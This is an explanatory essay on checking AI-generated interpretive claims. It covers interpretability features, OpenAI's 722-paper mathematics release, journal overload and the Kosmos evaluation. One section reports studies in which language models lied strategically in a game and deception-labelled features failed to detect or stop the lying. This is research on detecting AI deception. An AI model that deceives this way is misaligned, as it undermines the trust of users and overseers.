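# Verifying interpretive claims when AI produces more of them than researchers can check

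## Interpretive claims, measurements and the purpose of publishing for checking

Independent verification means having a claim checked by people who did not make it and do not depend on those who did. Scientists publish their findings largely to make this possible. AI systems now produce proofs, analyses and explanations much faster than people can check them. Many of these are interpretive claims, which go beyond the recorded data to state what something means, represents or does. For example, anyone can check the number of signs on a clay tablet by counting them again, but a recount can't settle a claim about what the signs mean.

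Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, is an unusually clear example of this difficulty. Its researchers can record every number a network computes, as often as they like, but they still disagree about what the numbers represent.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Engineers run training data through it, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons until the outputs are useful, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces likely continuations.

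A neuron in such a model might receive two numbers from the layer below, each between 0 and 2, multiply the first by 0.5 and the second by −0.3, and add the results to 0.1. It then passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If it receives 2 and 1 when the model processes the sentence "I never took the money", it passes on 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose the layer's two other neurons each pass on 0.3. Researchers call the list (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) the layer's activation on that sentence, and they also call each number in the list that neuron's activation. Real layers have thousands of neurons but do the same kind of arithmetic.

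A feature is a pattern in the activation that researchers take to stand for one concept. Suppose that any denial in a text activates the first and third neurons in the proportions 0.8 to 0.6, and any mention of money activates the first and second in the same proportions. The example sentence contains a denial and mentions money, and its activation is the sum of half of each pattern: 0.5 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.8, 0.3, 0.3). Someone who watched only the first neuron would see it respond to both denials and money, and might well conclude that the neuron makes no sense. Real neurons often give this impression. Interesting Engineering's *What makes AI brains tick?* describes one in a small language model that responded to academic references, English conversations, web requests and Korean text.

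To find such patterns, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of candidate patterns, usually many more than there are neurons, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error between the original activation and the rebuilt one, plus the total strength of the patterns in use multiplied by a constant that the researchers choose. In the example, the three separate neurons would also rebuild the activation perfectly, but their strengths of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 total 1.4. The strengths of the two patterns total 1.0, so training favours them.

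The autoencoder supplies patterns and their strengths, but labels such as "denial" and "money" are short descriptions that a person or another language model writes after looking at texts on which the feature was strong. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features and gave them labels such as DNA sequences, legal terms and Hebrew text. Later findings were less clear. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection.

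Suppose that the denial feature raises the activation of one neuron in the next layer, and that this neuron makes "innocent" more likely as the next word. A circuit is a subset of parts and connections like these that, on the researchers' account, carries out one behaviour. Researchers can test that account with an intervention, which means changing an activation or removing a part to see whether the output changes. Removing the denial feature from the example leaves (0.4, 0.3, 0). If "innocent" then becomes much less likely, the feature has some part in producing it. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, described how Anthropic added a Golden Gate Bridge feature to Claude's internal representation of every word, which made the chatbot bring the bridge into every answer.

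### Measurement, proof and interpretation

A measurement is a value obtained by a stated procedure that other people can repeat. An example is "The first neuron's activation on 'I never took the money' is 0.8." Anyone who uses the same network, sentence and position in the text will either get 0.8 or have found a mistake.

"The first neuron's activation never exceeds 1.1" is a different sort of statement, because a proof can settle it without running the network. The inputs lie between 0 and 2, so the term with 0.5 is at most 1, the term with −0.3 is at most 0, and the sum is at most 1.1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs that nobody has tried. A computer can also check every step. This is called formal verification, and mathematicians increasingly do it in a language called Lean. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the informal problem. Cornelio, Ito and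 colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that translating one into the other can introduce errors, and then the program certifies a proof of the wrong thing. They also doubt that the method can carry over to natural science in general, which has no agreed set of axioms.

"The first neuron detects deception" is an interpretation. The figure of 0.8 fits it, but would fit equally well if the neuron responded to denials, money or talk of crime. The speaker's sentence isn't deceptive if they really did leave the money alone, and the activation doesn't show whether they did. Testing the neuron on true denials, honest confessions and lies about the weather would help, since each test would rule out some of the alternatives. But someone has to think of the alternatives and decide what counts as deception before those measurements can bear on the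 claim. People disagree about whether this calls for a separate standard or only more of the usual care.

It is easy to move from measurement to interpretation without noticing. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) identifies, in each layer, the two sparse-autoencoder features whose activations differ most between truthful and deceptive instructions. The measurements show that some of these features activate strongly under one instruction and weakly under the other. The paper then names them "deception-associated features" and suggests that features in the middle layers silence a cue for truth while later ones amplify the deceptive output. "Associated" stays close to the data, but "silence" and "amplify" describe what the features do, which a difference in activation cannot establish by itself. The features might, for instance, be responding to the wording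 of the instruction.

A feature's label can also be completely wrong even when the measurements behind it are correct. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) put 38 language models into a party game in which a player gains by lying about which side they are on. All 38 lied at least once. The study then examined features in Google's Gemma with machine-written labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech", and most of them stayed inactive during the lies. In a separate test on Meta's Llama, turning deception features down as far as they would go did not stop the lying, although doing the same to a banana feature did stop the model from talking about bananas.

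DeLeeuw and colleagues leave open whether the labels are wrong or whether lying is spread over computations that no single feature captures. It is also possible that the labels correctly identify features that respond to text about deception, and that a model can deceive without activating those features. The results are preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials per model. In a second experiment, on 149 prompts about insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and found that the overall pattern of feature activations separated responses that went ahead with the trade from refusals. So at least in that setting, the activations carried information about conduct, but their labels were misleading.

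Features are not necessarily closer to concepts than raw activations are. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two as inputs to deception detectors in a larger Gemma model and found no clear advantage for features, apart from some gains in a setting that pressured the model to do harm. A detector's success rate on known lies is also a measurement, and researchers can obtain it without knowing what any feature means.

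The best-known reinterpretation in the field concerns neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper co-written by Nick Cammarata presented it as a clear example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the neuron responds to V shapes. That would also explain why it responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, as Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports, and why round shapes inhibit it. The network had not changed, so anyone could have reproduced the activations during those six years, got the same values, and still believed that the neuron mixed unrelated concepts.

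The new reading is still disputed. A revision to the essay on 30 October grants that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and says that the V is what they share. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. That definition affects the essay's main estimate. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in an early language model, GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, a figure that Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* traces to a random sample of 500. Sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, but it doesn't measure how far the figure would move if someone stricter than Cammarata decided what counts as "one main meaning", and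 nobody knows how large that effect would be.

### What publication was meant to achieve

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists hold one another to, two of which concern checking. One, which he called communism, is the opposite of secrecy: findings belong to the whole community, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, whom people admired for his talent but faulted for keeping important discoveries to himself. The other, organised scepticism, asks scientists to suspend judgement on a claim until they have examined it by empirical and logical criteria.

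Merton used these norms to explain why fraud seemed so rare in science. He saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people, and thought "the exacting scrutiny of fellow experts" was the more plausible explanation, though he did not count cases. This explanation also depends on the scrutiny taking place. A finding can meet the first norm by being public and still not meet the second because nobody examines it.

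He also worried that people who cannot check a theory may find a myth more plausible than an accredited theory, because the myth is closer to common sense. The label "deception" has a somewhat similar advantage over a list of activations.

Publishing a result does not by itself let a distant reader check it. *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's (1985) book on the early experimenters, describes how Robert Boyle addressed this problem in his trials with an air-pump, built in 1658–59 to draw the air out of a glass globe. Boyle thought an experience that one man had alone was not enough to establish a matter of fact, so he multiplied the witnesses in three ways. He performed trials before an audience, published instructions so that others could repeat them, and described each trial at such length, with engravings of the actual apparatus, that a reader could picture the scene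 and judge it without being there. Shapin and Schaffer call this last method virtual witnessing and consider it by far the most important of the three. Others rarely repeated the trials, and more than eight years after the first ones Boyle knew of few successful attempts.

The descriptions included failures. Two polished marble discs cling together in open air, and Boyle expected them to fall apart once the pump had removed the air around them. He reported that they stayed together, and blamed a leak in the pump. A reader could therefore see both the failed prediction and his excuse for it, and judge whether the excuse was too convenient.

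Boyle also tried to keep interpretation separate. He promised to leave "a conspicuous interval" between his accounts of what happened and his thoughts about why, so that a reader could accept the first without the second. He and his allies compared nature to a clock, because one can be sure of the hour it shows while being unsure how it works inside. In practice, he did not always keep the two apart. Shapin and Schaffer show that he first used the "spring" of the air, its tendency to push outward, as a notion to explain his results, and within a few years wrote about it as an established fact, without ever stating what justified the change. The term "deception feature" can change in the same way, from a guess about some activations in one paper to the name of a thing in the next.

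### What reproduction, replication and peer review check

Scientists now divide Boyle's task among several procedures. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results in a new study of the same question with new data. A third term, generalizability, refers to whether a result holds in other contexts or populations.

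For the neuron in the example, reproduction means running the same model on the same sentence and getting 0.8. This catches slips, bugs and invented numbers. Replication might mean collecting new lies and truths and checking whether the neuron again responds more strongly to the lies. The outcome is usually a matter of degree, and a failure takes further work to explain because it may come from an error in the original study or a real difference between the two studies. Even a clear success doesn't establish what the neuron detects. If the new lies are all denials, like the old ones, the replication will succeed whether the neuron detects deception or denial.

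In peer review, other specialists read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. *Toward an Engineering of Science* (Ma, 2026) divides what they judge into novelty, significance and validity, which is whether the evidence, methods and reasoning support the claims. A reviewer can often form a first view of novelty and significance from the abstract and a figure. Judging validity takes far longer, because the author has flattened a structure of claims, evidence and assumptions into prose, and the reviewer has to rebuild that structure before testing any part of it. Reviewers are well placed to notice that a paper has ignored the denial hypothesis, but they seldom have time to test it.

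These procedures don't provide certainty, and they don't need to. According to the National Academies, further research makes a claim more or less likely to be true. The problem arises when claims are produced faster than anyone can do that research.

### When producing a claim becomes cheap

All of this developed when producing a plausible finding took a great deal of work. Boyle's pump was among the most expensive equipment of its day, and a twentieth-century paper took expertise, data and months of labour. Ma argues that this expense and effort served as a rough, unplanned filter. Someone who had spent a year on a result was probably serious, and the number of such people was limited.

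The effort of writing a paper could filter out weak ones. Suppose a weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of getting past reviewers, and an acceptance is worth 300 hours of work to its author. Submitting a weak paper is then worth 30 hours on average. If the paper takes 200 hours to write, the author has no reason to try. If an AI system cuts that to one hour, the author gains by trying repeatedly, and reviewers who are as good as before face many more weak papers. Honest authors will also submit ideas they would once have dropped as not worth the effort.

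Ma calls the result epistemic pollution, an accumulation of work that looks sound but that nobody can rely on. Some signs of it are already visible. *Nature* reported that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for one large AI conference, and in October 2025 the main preprint server for computer science stopped taking survey articles that had not already passed peer review. These signs fit the argument, but they don't show how much weak work was kept out by the effort once needed to produce research. That effort was always a crude filter, because it let through mistakes that serious people had worked hard on, such as the cat-and-car reading.

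Checking papers has not become easier at the same rate as producing them. Ma's explanation is that an author produces a paper once, but everyone who wants to verify it has to repeat the work of checking. A better generator multiplies the number of papers with little extra effort, while even a better checker has to go through them one by one. Ma therefore doubts that stronger AI alone will restore the balance, since paper mills and careless authors can use whatever is cheapest. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright also identifies verification as the bottleneck and adds that no single method of verification works for every field: physicists rely on mathematical consistency and repeatable experiments, and doctors on clinical trials.

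The imbalance is worse for some kinds of claim than for others. A computer can repeat a measurement on a public network with little human effort. A proof in Lean is easy to check once someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one, though even mathematicians face a problem of volume, as when OpenAI released 722 papers. Interpretations have no comparably easy check. The organisers of the 2026 NeurIPS workshop *AI for Science* ask how scientists should judge AI-generated claims when the truth is "expensive, delayed, incomplete, or unavailable", and it is often hard to say what would make a claim about a neuron's meaning true.

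The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) took a language model with 442,368 neurons of one type, pushed each neuron's activation up and then down, and asked the model who it was each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. One person reading a reply a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than seven working years to read them all. That would show whether the library had sorted the replies correctly, but not what any of the neurons does when its activation is left unchanged.

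## Publication under volume: OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, all produced by an AI model that nobody outside the company could use. Mathematics should handle a large volume of claims better than most fields, because a computer can check the logic of a proof written in Lean, so no referee has to. But fewer than half of the main results have a Lean proof. Experts still have to check the others line by line, and even the formally checked results require considerable work from a reader.

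### The release and its corrections

According to OpenAI's announcement of 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model's training began on 28 August. In the three and a half weeks before the announcement, the model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

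OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 "result families". A family can hold a main result and its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The 722 manuscripts therefore don't represent 722 separate discoveries. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

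A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One had a wrong sign in a central argument, and the other two relied on a construction from it. The company also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting a single outdated citation, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) recounts. The sign error was found after publication, though the check could have been done before, and accounts differ on who found it. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

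The 17 affected manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. That figure covers only problems found within a day, so it is little help in estimating how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. On 29 November, Infobae, which quotes him, was still reporting only the three withdrawals.

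Published counts of the Lean proofs appear to conflict, probably because they count different things. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the solved problems had a Lean proof at the time of the release. Later that week, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, put the number at 300 main results in Information Age (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) and Infobae's November article both give a share of about 42%. The 127 problems would be 34% of the 372 families, and the 300 results would be 42% of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals. If so, the share hardly changed between the second week of October and the end of November, although OpenAI had promised further formalisations. The November figure may also have been out of date.

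### What a Lean proof settles

Lean would reject a proof with a wrong sign like the one in October, but it guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement as somebody typed it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of about a hundred of the families, includes one called "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors". In this old puzzle, two points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. Suppose whoever typed the formal statement had written "at most one unit apart". Any six points inside a circle one unit across would then need six different colours, so five would be too few. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, and the puzzle would remain unsolved. Anyone comparing the two statements would quickly notice this slip, but statements in research mathematics often rest on long chains of definitions, any of which can contain a similar error. Lee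 notes that AI-generated formalisations have had problems before, including the one for Navier–Stokes, and thinks it unclear whether mathematicians will accept OpenAI's.

A proof can be correct without being new, as an earlier OpenAI release shows. On 1 August the company published ten results in 249 pages, each with its own Lean certificate, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI announced that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to Scientific American. The certificates could not reveal this because Lean checks only whether the steps of a proof are valid.

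Someone also has to decide which results matter. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 of the October manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and told *New Scientist* that only seven seemed relevant and only one was formally verified. A Lean proof for one of the other 23 would have shown that the result was correct, but would not have given him more reason to read it. Experts cannot settle a result's importance conclusively when it appears, because that importance can take years to become clear. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, told *Hindustan Times* that the importance of a problem ultimately depends on the avenues it opens and on what its proof reveals about other problems.

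A correct proof may also teach its readers nothing. Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, tried to read the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Others were more positive. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. But even a paper with good citations can be impossible to learn from, and translating it into Lean rarely helps, since a Lean file spells out every step without showing which one contains the main idea.

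Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard later that month came to a similar view of formal proof. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the libraries of definitions that formal statements depend on. It also recommends publication formats that make more room for exposition, and changes in how departments review and hire, though it says these may give faculty more work for a time.

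### The backlog in expert-weeks

By a rough calculation, formal checking could save experts years of work. If an expert needs two weeks to check one paper, 722 papers take 1,444 weeks, or about 28 years of one person's work without holidays. The two-week figure is invented and probably too low for this release, in which many papers run past 100 pages. If computers have checked 42% of the papers and nobody needs to recheck those, 419 papers remain and the backlog falls to 16 years. If computers have checked 90%, it falls to less than three years.

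That assumes nobody needs to read a checked paper. Suppose instead that an expert still needs two working days per paper to compare the formal statement with the intended one, search for earlier work and judge whether the result matters.

| Share formally checked | Papers that need a full check | Backlog if checked papers need no reading | Backlog if each checked paper needs two days |
|---|---|---|---|
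| 0% | 722 | 1,444 weeks (28 years) | 1,444 weeks (28 years) |
| 42% | 419 | 838 weeks (16 years) | 959 weeks (18 years) |
| 90% | 72 | 144 weeks (3 years) | 404 weeks (8 years) |
| 100% | 0 | none | 289 weeks (6 years) |

At 90%, the two-day readings take up 260 of the 404 weeks, so more formal proofs would shorten the backlog only a little. Any large reduction would have to come from spending less time on the readings.

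A hundred experts could finish the 1,444 weeks of work in just over three months if any of them could check any paper, but a given paper may have only a handful of competent readers. The rate of production is a harder problem. OpenAI published the manuscripts 39 days after it began training the model. If a batch of this size arrived every 39 days, about 260 experts would have to read full time to keep up, or about 73 if computers had checked 90% of the papers and each of those took an expert two days.

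Experts can also save time by leaving some papers unread. If those in every field kept seven of every 30 papers, as Buzzard did, 168 would need a full check, which would take six and a half years. But one mathematician's choice in one field is weak evidence for that proportion, and sorting the papers is also slow. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts, which runs to about 40 pages.

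An unread paper does little harm until someone builds on it. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, had warned about this in June, when mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration on AI. The Indian Express article *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* quotes her as worrying that wrong results would clutter the literature and that errors would spread as others relied on them. The three withdrawn manuscripts are a small example of this. OpenAI could trace that error because all three were in its own repository, but no one keeps a similar list for all of mathematics.

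### What the Advisory Group asked for

OpenAI had consulted mathematicians before the release. In September it approached several of them about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, including Hairer, are unpaid, and AGMAI says it has no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

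The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published its advice on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest of the advice is for companies that continue this testing.

It builds on an old norm that mathematicians understand the argument of any paper they publish, have verified it themselves and take responsibility for it. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result, AGMAI wants it to go through the usual preprint, peer review and talks. For results that nobody yet understands, it wants the company to do much of the preparatory work and help pay for the rest. The table compares AGMAI's main requests with what OpenAI did, based on OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and the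 press reports already mentioned.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Came from a closed model; OpenAI plans to continue such tests |
| Cite related ideas and write each proof as a conventional paper | Uneven quality; OpenAI promises improvement in later releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, which keeps old versions public; the company is exploring alternatives |
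| Publish the model's name, the prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost | Estimates of computing use, and reasoning summaries for 10 of the 372 families; no name or prompts |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state each paper's status | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results, and a warning that some of the others could have errors |
| Explain the choice of problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems; no data on which ones defeated the model |
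| Support human understanding, with independent nonprofits deciding where the money goes | A promise to fund workshops and conferences, without dates |

Readers need the missing data on failures to judge any result that lacks a Lean proof. Suppose, again for illustration, that one wrong proof in 100 gets past OpenAI's screening. If the model failed on 3,600 problems, the release contains about 36 wrong results, or roughly one family in ten. If it failed on only 360, there are about four, or one in a hundred. The number of failures can't be worked out from the 4,000 figure, because OpenAI left out results that it thought too slight, and nobody outside the company knows how many. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems, which it says number in the thousands.

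Outsiders also do not know where the problems came from. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had generated these problems itself. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this.

The missing prompts and model name matter less for correctness than similar gaps would in an experiment. Nobody can repeat the model's run, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced. Disputes over credit, however, can depend on that. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. Outsiders would need records of what went into the model to resolve that dispute, because the proof alone is not enough.

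### Critics and OpenAI's reply

The sharpest criticism came from the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Terence Tao reposted on his blog, the association complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that OpenAI had ignored the central premise of AGMAI's advice. It called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It objected that a company had decided by itself what mathematicians would spend their time on, but did not identify a wrong proof.

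Mathematicians who had made no such pledge had already raised a similar worry. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields Medal winners published an open letter, which more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed. The medalists argued that companies that use open problems to test their models could shut down lines of inquiry early without producing new techniques or questions. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, AGMAI feared a two-tier field in which AI companies outpace everyone else.

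OpenAI replied that the manuscripts were raw research data and that it had never presented them as polished papers. It said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, that it welcomed peer review, and that it would withdraw anything it could not repair. Some people at earlier meetings remembered the company saying it would not release everything at once, but a spokesperson was "not aware" of any such promise.

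AGMAI's advice partly supports OpenAI. The group wanted significant results released as soon as possible, and where formalisation would cause an unacceptable delay, it asked only for a clear statement of what remained unchecked. Alex Townsend of Cornell went further and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have taken OpenAI little effort and given readers a reliable place to start. Releasing results quickly also has value, because someone can spend years on an open problem and would want to know that it has been solved. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics.

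The phrase "raw research data" is a weaker defence. AGMAI had pointed out that language models make it easy to improve a first draft, so a company should do that itself before it publishes. OpenAI left much of that work to its readers, who have less computing power and had no part in choosing the problems. On the evening of the release, AGMAI described the release as the beginning of the process of human understanding, "not the completion". *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes this remark.

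### The same pressure on journals

OpenAI's batch came from one identifiable source, with a warning about unchecked results, whereas journals receive a steady stream of papers from thousands of authors, who have no reason to attach one. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, discussed the journals' situation in a July editorial, *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), subtitled "Slower, worse, and more expensive". Zhao Bin of Fudan University replied a week later in Huxiu with *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026), a ten-point rebuttal that includes a Chinese translation of the editorial.

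Thorp argues that submissions are rising because AI speeds up both research and writing, and that more of them contain errors AI introduced. Software can flag an invented reference or an altered image, but a person then has to interpret each report and either raise it with the author or reject the paper. Better detection therefore also means more work for editors.

Zhao accepts that invented references and a heavier reviewing load are problems, but he blames a system that rewards researchers for the number of papers they publish. In his view, AI has only made an old kind of cheating easier. He would have AI do the first screening and people judge novelty and ethics. He also complains that Thorp gives no figures, such as how many bad papers got into *Science* or how much editorial time AI has saved.

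Some figures exist for medicine and biology. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers in the PubMed index and found that one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Three editors of a Taylor & Francis education journal wrote an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were wrong or invented. The publisher retracted it.

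The rise supports Thorp's account of the extra work, but Zhao's explanation would also predict it. The audit shows that some journals are missing bad references that anyone could find by looking them up. It cannot show how many papers reach false conclusions, because bad references can appear in sound studies and be absent from false ones. Checking whether the evidence supports a paper's conclusion is harder, and medicine has no equivalent of Lean for doing it.

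Thorp and Zhao disagree less about remedies than their titles suggest. Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, reports that Thorp wrote in January that AI would let scientists do more if they chose the right uses for it. By then, *Science* had spent a year working with a company called DataSeer to check whether its authors had shared their data and code, which is similar to the screening Zhao recommends.

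## Whether interpretation needs a different standard from measurement

Other people can rerun an analysis once its data and code are shared, but a rerun doesn't show whether the researchers drew the right conclusion from it. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports by the AI system of the same name, which analyses scientific data and writes up what it finds. The experts upheld 85.5% of the statements from data analysis and 82.1% of those from published literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted results.

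That gap could mean that interpretive claims need their own standard, or that they need the usual standard applied more strictly. It could also come partly from how the experts made their judgments.

### What the Kosmos experts judged

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in its reports cites either its own code or a publication.

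The percentages are enough to work out the counts. The smallest groups that could produce them contain 55, 28 and 19 statements, which add up to exactly 102, so no other split is possible. The last column of the table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals, the ranges of underlying rates that fit each result reasonably well.

| Type of statement | Upheld | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
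| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

With 19 interpretations, changing one verdict moves the share judged right by five percentage points. The true share for Kosmos could be anywhere from under half to about three quarters. The gap between interpretations and analyses is probably real, because if the two were equally reliable, a difference this unusual would turn up in about one sample in 50. But that calculation treats the statements as independent, and statements from the same report often depend on one another, so the true uncertainty is larger.

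The experts also checked data analyses and interpretations differently. To judge a data analysis, they wrote their own code without seeing Kosmos's, and their numbers didn't have to match exactly as long as the central idea held up. To judge an interpretation, they read the report without doing any analysis, and were told to assume that the summary of results was correct and ask only whether the inference was reasonable.

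An expert accepted one of Kosmos's interpretations of a mouse experiment and rejected another. Researchers had switched on certain brain cells in two groups of mice, then let one group cool down and kept the other warm. Kosmos inferred that a chemical difference between the groups came from temperature and not from the brain cells alone. The expert agreed, because the brain cells had been treated the same way in both groups. One kind of fat also had a share of 31.0% in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones, which Kosmos read as an adaptation that could help preserve cell membranes in the cold. The expert rejected that reading because untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and such a small change might not preserve anything.

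The expert added that the rejected interpretation could still be right if further data supported it, so "refuted" here meant "unsupported". When an analysis was marked "refuted", it meant that the expert had got a different result, as when Kosmos mixed up the values for some of the mice.

These rules make the 57.9% score for interpretations hard to compare with the 85.5% score for analyses. The 57.9% may overstate the share of interpretations that are true, because the experts assumed the underlying results were correct. If each interpretation rested on one analysis, and errors in the two were unrelated, both would be correct only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 = 0.495). The score may also understate the share, because a true interpretation fails if the report doesn't support it well enough. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically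 significant results as scientifically valuable.

Even when a result is reproduced closely, its interpretation can remain unsettled. For the 15 chemicals that changed most in the cooled mice, Kosmos's estimates matched the original research team's almost exactly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match). Both concluded that cold brains recycle nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also tried to rule out the possibility that the brains were making new nucleotides, but it had data only on chemical amounts. Settling the question would require measuring how the chemicals flow over time.

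### One standard for every claim

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations of neural networks should meet the same standard as other scientific claims. An explanation should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the work or change the input slightly. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to predict what will happen under untested conditions.

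Their main example is a neuron in a model that translates English into Spanish. "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't give the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model writes "el doctor". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that the neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model chooses gender by profession, or it might respond to men, in which case its activity isn't a sign of bias.

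Both readings fit every training example, so rerunning those examples can't show which, if either, is correct, but an ordinary measurement on new sentences can. If the neuron responds to doctors, it should be active for a woman who is a doctor and inactive for a man who teaches. If it responds to men, it should do the opposite. If it is active for both, each reading was too narrow.

For interpretive claims, reproducibility has to mean more than getting the same activations from a rerun. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls running the same software on the same hardware mere repeatability, and reserves "reproducibility" for tests that vary the instruments, operators, materials and methods of analysis. By that definition, rerunning the translation model on its training sentences does almost nothing to establish reproducibility.

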